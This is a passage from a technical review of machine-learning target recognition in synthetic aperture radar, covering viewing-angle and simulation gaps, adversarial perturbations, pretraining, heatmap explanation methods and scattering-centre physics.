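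Shaya proposes a simple safeguard in which software compares the radar's known depression angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle, and passes the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This seems sensible and does not require a better network. It is harder to apply to azimuth, because the software must first estimate which way the vehicle is facing.

### Training on simulated images

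Flying a radar around every vehicle at every angle is expensive, so engineers also compute training images from 3D models. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to test how well this works. It covers ten vehicle types and pairs each simulated image with a real one taken from the same angles.

The dataset's makers adjusted the doors, hatches and equipment of each 3D model to match photographs and records of the individual vehicle that the MSTAR radar had imaged. They also copied the radar settings and image processing. The remaining differences come from the simulation, which calculates the echoes approximately and has flat, empty ground and vehicles with no dents or dirt.

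Even these differences caused early networks to fail. A standard network scored close to 100% when it was trained on real images and tested on others from a similar angle, but the makers report a "dramatic performance hit" when it was trained only on simulated ones. Inkawhich shows that the features of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on photographs, grouped SAMPLE images by whether they were simulated or real instead of by vehicle. A classifier that gave each real image the label of the simulated image with the closest features was right 20.6% of the time, about twice as often as guessing.

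Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained on simulated images alone, whereas earlier methods had usually added simulated images to real ones. In a test that became common, a network trains on 806 simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and labels 539 real ones at 17 degrees. A talk abstract from IEEE AESS, *Deep Learning Based Advanced SAR Automatic Target Recognition Algorithms*, reports 95% accuracy for fully simulated training, and *IRASNet* (2024) lists earlier methods at about 93.5% to 95%. With only 539 test images, a score of 95% is uncertain by nearly two percentage points either way, so these scores are too close to rank the methods reliably.

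Pixel values in SAR images span four or five powers of ten, and with ordinary scaling, a few very bright pixels dominate training. Kreucher generally got better results by keeping only the 400 brightest pixels and rounding them to six levels. Kreucher also augmented the training images by shifting the vehicle, blurring the image, adding clutter and swapping some bright pixels with their neighbours, which imitates small differences between the 3D model and the real vehicle.

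Kreucher considers augmentation crucial, but the comparison does not measure its effect because all the networks were trained with it. The test is otherwise careful. Kreucher trained each network 100 times and averaged the scores after the final pass through the data. Choosing the pass that scored best on real images would have required labels that are supposed to be unavailable.

SAMPLE is a better test than standard MSTAR in one respect. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes its simulated ground as a uniform random surface. If that surface is the same for every class, a network can't learn to recognise vehicles by the ground around them.

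The close pairing still leaves other questions open. All the images show azimuths between 10 and 80 degrees, less than a quarter of the full circle. Each vehicle type appears in a single version, and the makers shifted the real images to align their targets with the simulated ones. Most importantly, the 3D models match the specific vehicles in the test. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) calls this a very favourable scenario that is unlikely to occur in operations, where an enemy's tank may carry different equipment from the model.

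*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models trained on Full* (2022) tested a less favourable case, in which the simulated MSTAR vehicles differed significantly from the real ones. Its best method reached 75%, which is probably a better guide than 95% to how well simulation would work for a vehicle that nobody has been able to photograph closely.

### The Air Force account of 2021

The best-known example of this kind of failure in a military program comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by December 2021, quotes him on a then-recent test of an experimental target recognition program.

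According to Simpson, the program first received data from a sensor searching at an oblique angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, and then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. He said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data.

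Someone presumably measured the program's accuracy, but both figures come only from Simpson's remarks, and the first is stated as approximate. The article does not give the number of images, the type of sensor or the design of the program. It also does not say whether 25% refers to finding missiles or identifying them, or how the program computed its confidence. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is impossible to tell from this account which change caused the failure.

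HotHardware's retelling, *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, wrongly describes the weapon as a surface-to-air missile. The mistake may have come from a later passage in the Defense One article, which mentions such missiles as an example of something hard to photograph.

This account comes from a named official who spoke soon after the test, unlike the legend of the tanks and the weather. It is also plausible, because in Liu and colleagues' tests, networks trained at a depression angle of 15 degrees scored at most 21.3% at 60 degrees. The tasks differ, so this result doesn't confirm Simpson's figure, but a loss of this size is not unusual when the view becomes much steeper.

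### Deliberate perturbation as the worst case

Unlike a change in angle or weather, an adversarial perturbation is chosen to make the network fail, which makes it the worst case. It can be very small because a network adds up evidence from many pixels.

Take a linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the products. A chip of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 of them. Suppose the weights average 0.05 in size, ignoring their signs, and each pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score. The total change is

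16,384 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 8.2

With two classes, a shift of 8 in the difference between their logits can move the correct class from 4 ahead to 4 behind. Its probability then falls from 98% to 2%, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.01.

Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because most of the changes cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and each pixel moves up or down at random, the typical shift is about 0.06, or 1/128 of the worst case. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of speckle and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to mislead it. The worst-case sum also guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can reverse a lead of more than 8.2.

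Deep networks are not linear overall, but the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analysed are linear within each region of inputs, so the same arithmetic applies to a change that stays inside one region. A change that crosses into another region may have a larger or smaller effect.

In radar, the main question is whether anyone could physically produce such a change. An adversary on the ground can alter the scene but cannot edit the image's pixels. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) criticises earlier studies for borrowing methods developed for photographs, because the response from a real reflector spreads over several pixels in a pattern set by the radar. It adds that a physical attempt would depend on knowing the platform, resolution and imaging mode.

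The more realistic radar studies are still simulations. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) computes how extra reflecting objects near a target would appear in a radar image, but does not test real objects. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) uses the real images in SAMPLE, but alters them in software. These studies show that classifiers are vulnerable to such changes, but do not show that an opponent could exploit this reliably from the ground. In infrared, researchers have carried out physical tests against pedestrian detectors at short range, but this task is very different from recognising vehicles from the air.

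The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training chip x with label y, the program searches for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε at any pixel, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered chip:

minimise the average of max loss(x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The IEEE AESS talk proposes adversarial training for perturbed radar images. It may also help with changes that weren't designed to fool the network, because it discourages the network from relying on many tiny details. The method that reached 75% with poorly matched simulations combined adversarial training with randomised simulation settings, so that figure doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed. Training with a small ε doesn't protect against a large change in viewing angle, which alters many pixels by far more than 0.01.

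### What large-scale pretraining adds

Self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn general features from unlabelled images before it is trained on labelled vehicles. To measure how much this helps, Inkawhich took DINOv2 and continued pretraining it on about 110,000 SAR images, mostly from collections of ships, land cover and simulated vehicles. Another version was also pretrained on the 68,000 training images from ATRNet-STAR's random split, without their labels.

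He then adapted each version to several tasks with labelled images, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, so the mix of classes does not affect it.

| Change between training and test | Photographs only | Plus SAR images | Plus unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, depression angle changed by 13° | 84.8% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
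| SAMPLE, simulated → real | 58.8% | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, depression | 45.6% | 44.1% | 63.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, azimuth | 34.8% | 36.6% | 66.0% |
| ATRNet-STAR, scene | 23.0% | 27.1% | 47.6% |
| ATRNet-STAR, band | 95.2% | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| ATRNet-STAR, polarisation | 87.7% | 84.5% | 95.5% |

Using the general SAR images in pretraining raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points on MSTAR and SAMPLE. On ATRNet-STAR, it raised accuracy by 4 points when the scene changed and 2 when the azimuth changed, but slightly reduced it in the other three tests. These results give little reason to expect pretraining to solve the problem of new angles and scenes.

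The last column looks much better, but its ATRNet-STAR results depend on pretraining that included the test conditions. Because the random split puts 70% of all chips in its training set, about 70% of the images in each of these tests should also have been in the pretraining data. Inkawhich acknowledges the overlap and defends the test as a model of a real situation, in which engineers collect unlabelled images from where the system will work and adapt it before use. That is a fair defence if there is time to collect them, but the test does not show how the network would perform on its first flight over unfamiliar terrain.

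The overlap does not affect the SAMPLE result, because neither version's pretraining included SAMPLE. Adding the ATRNet-STAR images still raised accuracy by 11 points. This is good evidence that more varied radar data can help with a shift those data do not contain. SARATR-X did even better on SAMPLE, reaching 89.0% after all of its weights were fine-tuned on the task.

Adjusting all the weights can give worse results than LoRA. For the version that had seen unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images, it gave 33.9% in the scene test, compared with 47.6% for LoRA, and 43.7% in the azimuth test, compared with 66.0%. A plausible explanation is that training on a narrow set of labelled views overwrote features that would have worked on the other views.

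Pretraining on SAR images is most useful when labels are scarce. On the random split of ATRNet-STAR, with ten labelled chips per vehicle type, the version with general SAR pretraining scored 22.1% and the one pretrained only on photographs scored 14.8%. With 100 chips per type, they scored 60.5% and 61.5% respectively.

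## Finding which parts of an image drive the answer

A drop in accuracy from one viewing angle to another shows that something in the new images misled the network, but not which part of the images was responsible. Researchers look for that part with post hoc explanations, most of which produce a heatmap. The three main ways to make a heatmap are to hide part of the image and record how the network's output changes, to trace the score back through the network's layers, and to fit a simple model that imitates the network near one image. These methods measure different things, so their heatmaps for the same image can differ even when none of them is faulty.

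A toy network makes the difference visible. Suppose its score for "tank" depends on two patches, the turret and the gun, through

s = min(1, t + g)

where t and g are each 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is black. Either patch alone is enough for the full score of 1.

### Hiding a region

Masking, also called occlusion, asks how much the score would drop if a region were missing. The program runs the network on the chip x, replaces a region R with a fill value, usually black, and runs the network again:

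influence of R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced)

The method repeats this for every region and colours each one by its influence. It is easy to understand and needs no access to the network's weights, but it needs one run of the network per region. For microscope slides of prostate tissue, *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) reports 30 to 90 minutes per slide. A radar chip is much smaller, so time is seldom a problem.

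In the toy network, hiding either the turret or the gun leaves the score at 1, but hiding both brings it to 0. Moving a small mask over the tank would therefore not change the score at any position. Testing pairs of positions would reveal that the score depends on these two parts, but 576 mask positions make 165,600 pairs.

### Tracing the score back

Gradient methods identify the pixels where a slight change would affect the score most. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score f changes with pixel i. One backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel, using the same calculation that adjusts the weights in training. The simplest heatmap, often called a saliency map, shows the size of this rate at each pixel.

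In the toy network, t + g is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a slight dimming of either patch changes nothing and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′, usually black, to the real one:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

As the two patches brighten together from black, the score rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat. Each patch therefore gets a contribution of 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the whole change in the score.

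Grad-CAM, the gradient method that radar researchers use most often, works on the maps from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let A(k) be map number k and s the score for the class of interest. The program averages the gradient over all Z positions in the map to get one weight per map:

α(k) = (1/Z) Σ ∂s/∂A(k)ᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

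heatmap = max(0, Σ α(k) A(k))

Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. At the turret their values are 3 and 1, so their weighted sum is 1.3. At a patch of grass their values are 0 and 4, so the sum is −0.8. The heatmap shows negative sums as 0, so grass that counts against "tank" looks the same as grass that has no effect.

The result is also coarse, as *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods* (2025) notes. If the last feature maps measure 8 by 8 and the chip measures 128 by 128 pixels, each value covers 16 by 16 pixels. On an MSTAR chip, that is a square nearly five metres across, which is too large to separate a turret from the hull.

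### Imitating the network near one image

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) asks which regions would matter most in a simple model that behaves like the network for small variations of one chip. The program divides the chip into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the chip with random patches hidden and records the network's score for each. It then fits

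g(z) = w₀ + Σ wₖ zₖ

where zₖ is 1 if patch k is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original chip count more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the number of non-zero weights small. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation. A related method, KernelSHAP, chooses the weighting so that the results approximate Shapley values.

The toy network's surrogate, fitted with equal weight to all four combinations of turret and gun, is g = 0.25 + 0.5t + 0.5g′, where t stands for the turret and g′ for the gun. It credits both patches, unlike masking one patch at a time. But it predicts 1.25 for the complete tank, whose score is 1, because a linear formula cannot represent the rule that either patch is enough. A surrogate's weights are less reliable when it fits the network poorly, so a LIME picture should include a measure of the fitting error.

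Mandeep, Pannu and Malhi (2020), in *Deep learning-based explainable target classification for synthetic aperture radar images*, applied LIME to a network that labels eight MSTAR classes with about 98.8% accuracy. They outline patches on example chips but do not test whether the network depends on them. Their preprocessing gives a reason to doubt that it does. Chip sizes ranged from 54 by 54 to 198 by 198 pixels, depending on the class, and they enlarged every chip to 200 by 200, so the amount of blur could have revealed the class. LIME would have had trouble showing this, because hiding a few patches leaves the blur visible everywhere else.

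### Removing the target, the shadow and the clutter

The most thorough masking study of SAR recognition is *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020). They retrained AlexNet, a network pretrained on photographs, on the ten MSTAR vehicles and reached 98% accuracy on the standard test. Then, without retraining the network again, they used the SARbake outlines to black out the target, shadow and clutter in every test chip, singly and in every combination. The table gives the share of chips the network still labelled correctly, for all classes and for five vehicles whose results differed widely.

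| Visible regions | All classes | T-72 tank | BRDM-2 scout car | D7 bulldozer | ZIL-131 truck | ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 98% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 97% | 4% |
| Target and clutter | 65% | 94% | 13% | 15% | 74% | 72% |
| Target and shadow | 33% | 17% | 9% | 87% | 34% | 99% |
| Target only | 34% | 16% | 3% | 88% | 36% | 99% |
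| Clutter only | 23% | 0% | 37% | 0% | 97% | 4% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 0% | 3% | 80% | 48% | 4% |

Hiding the target lowered accuracy by 71 percentage points, hiding the clutter by 65, and hiding the shadow by 33. The order of importance is the same when only one region is visible. Belloni and colleagues attribute part of the clutter's influence to the matching ground in MSTAR's training and test chips. Some of its influence may be legitimate, because echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can land in the clutter region and carry information about the vehicle's height.

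The results varied greatly between classes, which the averages do not show. The network needed both target and clutter to recognise the T-72, but only the target to recognise the ZSU-234. It still recognised 88% of BRDM-2 chips with the vehicle blacked out, but only 13% with the shadow blacked out.

Some of these rates probably reflect the network's response to black pixels more than its ability to recognise vehicles. The D7 scores 80% to 88% whenever the clutter is black, and at most 15% when the clutter is visible and something else is hidden. The ZIL-131 scores 97% from clutter alone. One likely reason is that the network gives these two labels to many chips it cannot recognise, and is right when a chip happens to show that vehicle. For the ZSU-234, the reason may be contrast, since it stands out from its surroundings more than the other nine vehicles do, and black ground gives every vehicle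 an extreme contrast.

However, guessing cannot explain all of the results. If the label had nothing to do with the vehicle, the rates for the ten classes would add up to 100%. They add up to 151% for chips with only the shadow, 227% with only the clutter and 314% with only the target. Allowing for guessing therefore doesn't change the order of the regions.

### Why a masked chip can mislead

No chip in the training data has a blacked-out region, so a masked chip is an unfamiliar input. When masking changes the label, the network may have lost evidence it relied on, or the black region itself may have caused the change. Training on partial chips removes the second cause. Heiligers and Huizing trained networks this way, and they scored far higher from the target or the shadow alone than Belloni and colleagues' network did. But those were different networks, so their scores do not show what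 Belloni and colleagues' network relied on.

The mask's shape and fill value also affect the result. Blacking out a vehicle along its outline leaves a silhouette, from which a network could infer the vehicle's size. This may have helped with the BRDM-2. A black fill also changes the shadow less than the other regions, because the shadow is already dark. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling hidden regions with values drawn from the clutter. If two or three different fills give the same ranking, an engineer can be more confident that it does not depend on the mask.

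### The moving mask

To find which parts of the vehicle mattered, Belloni and colleagues shifted and rotated the test chips so that every vehicle was centred and faced right. They grouped the chips by class and placed an 11-by-11-pixel black square, about 3.3 metres wide on the ground, in the top left corner of each chip. On a map of the chip, they gave the 5-by-5-pixel area at the centre of the square a value equal to the share of chips that the network still labelled correctly. They repeated this, moving the square five pixels at a time, until they had covered the chip. Dark areas on the finished map show which parts of the image the network needed to label the chips correctly. Averaging over a group brings out the features its members share and smooths the speckle of single chips.

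For the T-72, the BMP-2 personnel carrier, the ZSU-234 and the 2S1 howitzer, the darkest area was behind the centre of the vehicle, at the turret. For the bulldozer, the darkest area was the cab, and the blade at the front was also dark. These parts are tall or distinctive, so the maps match what an engineer would expect.

The maps for the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70 personnel carrier showed the reverse. The vehicle was brighter than its surroundings, so covering part of the ground harmed recognition more than covering part of the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues take this as a sign that the network recognised both vehicles from the background. The map for the ZIL-131 showed no critical area, for which they offer two explanations. Several parts may each have been enough, which matches the toy network, or the network may assign this label when it is uncertain, which matches the unrecognised chips.

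They also grouped the chips by orientation into five ranges of 72 degrees. In most ranges, the critical area was on the side facing the radar, where the echoes are strongest. The turret or cab area was critical in all five. Averaging the map over all orientations would hide the first pattern, because the side facing the radar changes from chip to chip.

Chips with different orientations also activated different filters in the network, although the training loss contains no term for orientation. Belloni and colleagues listed the 20 filters in each layer that responded most strongly to each chip and compared the lists between groups. The lists differed up to eight times as much between orientation groups as between random groups.

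### The effect of augmentation on the maps

A second AlexNet, trained without augmentation, scored 95.1% on the aligned chips, compared with 98.5% for the network trained on randomly shifted copies. The second network's maps were darker overall because hiding any area caused more errors, and the critical areas were larger and blurred. For the 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-70 and ZIL-131, this network seemed to depend more on the background than on the vehicle.

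Belloni and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes a network easier to explain as well as more accurate. They compared only one network trained with augmentation and one without, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. They repeated the comparison on MGTD, their own laboratory images of three model vehicles about 1.5 metres long, where augmentation raised accuracy on the aligned images from 67% to 91%. The two networks relied on different parts of these images. For the T-72 model, the network trained without augmentation needed only the front, while the one trained with it needed the front and the rear. The location of the evidence therefore depends on the trained network as well as the vehicle, so engineers have to recompute the maps after retraining.

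### Nine methods on six networks

Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories compared nine explanation methods on the same six networks in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024). They trained the networks on simulated SAMPLE images and tested them on real ones. The networks ranged from ShuffleNet, with about 350,000 weights and 91% accuracy, to VGG16, with 134 million weights and 94% accuracy.

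By eye, most heatmaps placed the strongest evidence on or near the vehicle, and the larger networks had cleaner maps. For VGG16 and an M35 cargo truck, all nine methods marked the same bright point at the tip of the vehicle. Occlusion gave the cleanest maps, while KernelSHAP and deconvolution gave noisy ones. KernelSHAP's maps were noisy because its large square patches covered parts of both the vehicle and the ground.

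Judging heatmaps by eye is a weak test, so Bauer and colleagues also measured faithfulness. They blanked sets of pixels and checked whether the score fell most for the pixels that the heatmap had marked as most influential. Deconvolution produced faithful heatmaps for only the two EfficientNet networks, while feature ablation, which blanks small squares one at a time, did so for all six networks. Plain saliency maps were concise but had low faithfulness for every network.

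The test blanks pixels, which favors feature ablation because that method computes its heatmap the same way. A high score shows that the heatmap predicts the effect of blanking, but the network may respond differently to a real change, such as a closed hatch.

Bauer and colleagues also checked whether the heatmaps concentrated on the target or the shadow. The heatmaps for VGG16 clearly favoured the target, while the difference was less clear for the small network MnasNet. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the low values for shadows. Several of the methods compare the image with a black baseline, and a shadow is already nearly black, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero regardless of how the network uses the shadow. They recommend deconvolution, saliency or input × gradient for this purpose. Input × gradient seems a poor choice, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's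 own value, which is also close to zero in a shadow unless preprocessing has shifted the scale.

When Bauer and colleagues grouped the methods by their results, related methods fell into the same groups. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient method and masking. They found no method that was best for every network, and advise using several.

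### Speckle and the temptation of tidy maps

Speckle makes single-chip heatmaps hard to read. Input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so speckle in the image carries over into the heatmap. An 11-by-11 mask covers 121 pixels at once, which averages out much of the speckle but loses detail.

Several researchers have designed heatmaps for radar. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *SC-SM CAM*, compared methods on ten MSTAR chips by how well the highlighted region matched a hand-drawn outline of the target. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Grad-CAM scored between 0.003 and 0.254. Their own method scored between 0.556 and 0.729, largely because it multiplies the network's maps by the radar image, which suppresses everything dark. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images*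 (2025) continues this work and reports maps that preserve more of the target's detail.

Overlap with the target is the wrong measure for finding errors because it is valid only if the network uses the target. If the network relied on the grass instead, an accurate heatmap would score close to zero, and a method that always highlights the brightest object would score well. Feng and colleagues think Grad-CAM probably scored low because it was designed for photographs, which are formed differently from SAR images. The scores could also be low because the network did rely on the ground, and overlap can't be used to distinguish the two causes.

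In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a graph neural network for MSTAR that reached 99.2% accuracy. It treats each pixel as a node linked to its eight neighbours, and each layer updates a node from its own value and the average over its neighbourhood. The program also marks the pixels whose nodes contributed most to the label. They report that correct labels rested on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often rested on the background. In their examples, a 2S1 labelled correctly with 53% confidence has marks on the vehicle and shadow. The marks are scattered over the ground for a BTR-70 labelled as a BMP-2 with 46% confidence and a T-72 labelled as a BRDM-2 with 27%.

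If this pattern held generally, marks on the background could be a sign of a wrong label. The evidence is thin: a few pictures, with no count of how often correct labels also come with such marks. They might often do so, because the accurate networks that Li and colleagues examined with regional Shapley values also drew on clutter. Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders to consider the background when a label is wrong, but commanders in the field don't yet know which labels are wrong.

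### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the network. An edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, would outline a tank without using the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two tests to detect such heatmaps.

One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, in all layers at once, cumulatively from the output layer back, or in a single layer while the others stay trained. Since the weights hold everything the network has learned, a heatmap that explains its behaviour should change. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. The other test trains a network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those from the network trained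 on the correct labels.

Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), their maps depended on neither the network's weights nor the training labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced maps showing much the same zero whether the network had learned digits or random labels. The 2024 review also notes that numerical measures sometimes detected differences between maps that looked alike to a person.

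*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the result of a sanity check. It combines two objects in one image and trains one network to name the first and another to name the second. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed. The paper agrees that a useful heatmap must depend on the network, and disputes only the verdict on particular methods.

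The objection applies fairly strongly to MSTAR, where each chip has one bright object in the middle. Maps from a good network and a random one could both mark that object, for different reasons. A fairer radar test would place two vehicles in a chip and train networks to name the left or the right one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both of the original tests to networks that search whole images. This is useful for studying false detections because they arise in whole scenes.

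Passing is a minimum requirement. A heatmap may change with the weights and still point to the wrong region.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Engineers most need help finding shortcuts they have not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations reveal such shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network changed its prediction to the class trained with the shortcut. They called a network defective if it did so for more than 85% of the images and sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

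They compared heatmaps using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and random images score close to 0. The heatmaps worked fairly well when the image contained the tag and the user knew to look for it. On the hand X-rays, heatmaps from defective networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag. But heatmaps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. Similarly, a heatmap of a radar chip might highlight a bright fence post beside a tank even if the post didn't affect the label.

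The blurred background was much harder to detect. None of the heatmap methods revealed it reliably, even when Adebayo and colleagues knew it was there. In radar, the nearest equivalents are contrast and ground texture, the cues that Li and colleagues found in MSTAR. Both are spread over the chip and have no outline for a heatmap to highlight.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a defective network with no explanation, the median answer was 4. With heatmaps it was 3, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts, so heatmaps made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to the fault. The only group to reject the defective network, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how much a class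 depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures were hard to interpret. In their trial, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known shortcuts, where ideal ones scored 1. They replaced the human viewer with a second network, trained to tell from one explanation whether the explained model used a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, then used 70 of each to train the second network and the other 30 of each to test it.

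Using heatmaps, the judge was right 72% to 83% of the time on simple computer-drawn shapes, compared with 50% for guessing. On images of coloured 3D objects, it was right at least 98.7% of the time. It succeeded even on images from other classes that lacked the shortcut, where a person could see no obvious sign of it. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people miss.

This does not overturn the earlier result, because the judge learned from models with the same planted shortcut, whereas the engineer does not know which shortcut to look for. A radar laboratory could train such a judge to recognise reliance on contrast or on speckle by planting each shortcut in MSTAR, but it would have to think of the shortcut first.

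More recent methods try to rely less on human inspection. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare heatmaps statistically over a whole dataset, because people cannot see some of the cues that networks use in medical scans. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining heatmaps assumes the shortcut is in the same place in every image. This is roughly true of centred MSTAR chips, but not of trees and fences scattered over a scene.

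Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this revealed planted patches that ordinary heatmaps missed. If a network labelled a tank from the ground around it, such a method might help an engineer find the strip of grass in the training chips that caused the error. None of the three methods was developed on radar images.

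### What a heatmap of a false detection can establish

Suppose a discriminator gives an image chip of a hedge a 96% probability of containing a vehicle, and the heatmap marks five bright points in a row. The engineer covers the row, first with black and then with values drawn from the surrounding clutter, and the probability falls to 20% both times. She can now be fairly sure that the detection depended on that row. If covering it had changed nothing, the heatmap could have been wrong, or another part of the hedge could have been enough to produce the detection by itself.

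The heatmap is the same whether the network responded to the brightness of the points in the row, their spacing, or their contrast with the ground, but each explanation predicts different errors. If the network responded to brightness, it should also mistake metal gates and road signs for vehicles. If it responded to the spacing, which happens to match the wheels of a truck, the error may vanish when the aircraft turns by a few degrees and return at the next fence with similar posts. If it responded to contrast, the same hedge could pass as a vehicle on dry grass but not on wet grass.

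To choose between these explanations, she has to keep the points in the image and change one property at a time, by dimming them, moving them apart or brightening the ground. Even then, she cannot learn from one chip how often such hedges occur or what share of them the network would accept.

With a closed-set classifier, the heatmap can also draw attention away from the cause of an error. If the classifier labels a tractor "tank", the heatmap marks the region that raised the score for "tank", but it doesn't show that the classifier has no label for tractors.

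## Explaining radar recognition through scattering physics

When a heatmap highlights part of a photograph, a person can usually name what is there, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. In a SAR image, the highlighted part may be only a bright pixel. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) describes a radar target as a collection of discrete scattering centres, or scatterers, which are small areas from which strong echoes seem to come. The bright pixel could be a corner of the hull, the edge of a plate, or two weaker reflectors whose echoes reinforced each other.

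The type of reflector affects whether a false detection persists as the view changes. If three-plate corners on a building caused the error, it should persist as the aircraft flies past, because such corners stay bright over a wide range of angles. If a flat plate caused it, the error should soon disappear. Bauer and colleagues use "interpretability" for this step of turning low-level results, such as heatmaps, into terms a person understands.

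### The scattering centre model

At high frequencies, the echo from a vehicle is close to the sum of the echoes from its separate scatterers. The attributed scattering centre model expresses the echo at frequency f and azimuth φ as

E(f, φ) = Σ Aᵢ × (j f/f_c)^αᵢ × sinc[(2πf/c) Lᵢ sin(φ − φᵢ)] × e^(−2πfγᵢ sin φ) × e^(−j(4πf/c)(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ))

Here c is the speed of light, f_c is the radar's centre frequency, j is the square root of −1, and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. For each scatterer, A is the amplitude, or strength, and x and y are its position coordinates. L is its length, which is zero for a point-like reflector, and φᵢ is the azimuth at which a long reflector faces the radar. The number γ describes how the strength of a point-like reflector changes with angle, and α describes how the strength changes with frequency.

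Together, α and L indicate the shape of the reflector. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, list these combinations:

| Reflector | α | L |
|---|---|---|
| Dihedral (two plates meeting at a right angle) | 1 | above 0 |
| Trihedral (three plates meeting in a corner) | 1 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0.5 | above 0 |
| Top hat (upright cylinder on a flat surface) | 0.5 | 0 |
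| Sphere | 0 | 0 |
| Edge facing the radar | 0 | above 0 |
| Edge at an angle to the radar | −0.5 | above 0 |
| Tip of a corner | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a radar with a centre frequency of 10 GHz (a wavelength of 3 cm) views a trihedral 3 m beyond the centre of the scene and 3 m to one side. L is zero, so the sinc factor is 1, and the factor after it is also 1 if γ is zero. To resolve details of 30 cm, the radar sweeps through about 0.5 GHz and views the scene over about 2.9 degrees of azimuth. During the frequency sweep, the last factor changes the echo's phase by 2 × 3 m × 0.5 GHz / c = 10 full cycles. The change in azimuth produces another 10. Image processing uses the rates at which the phase changes with frequency and azimuth to form a bright point at the trihedral's position.

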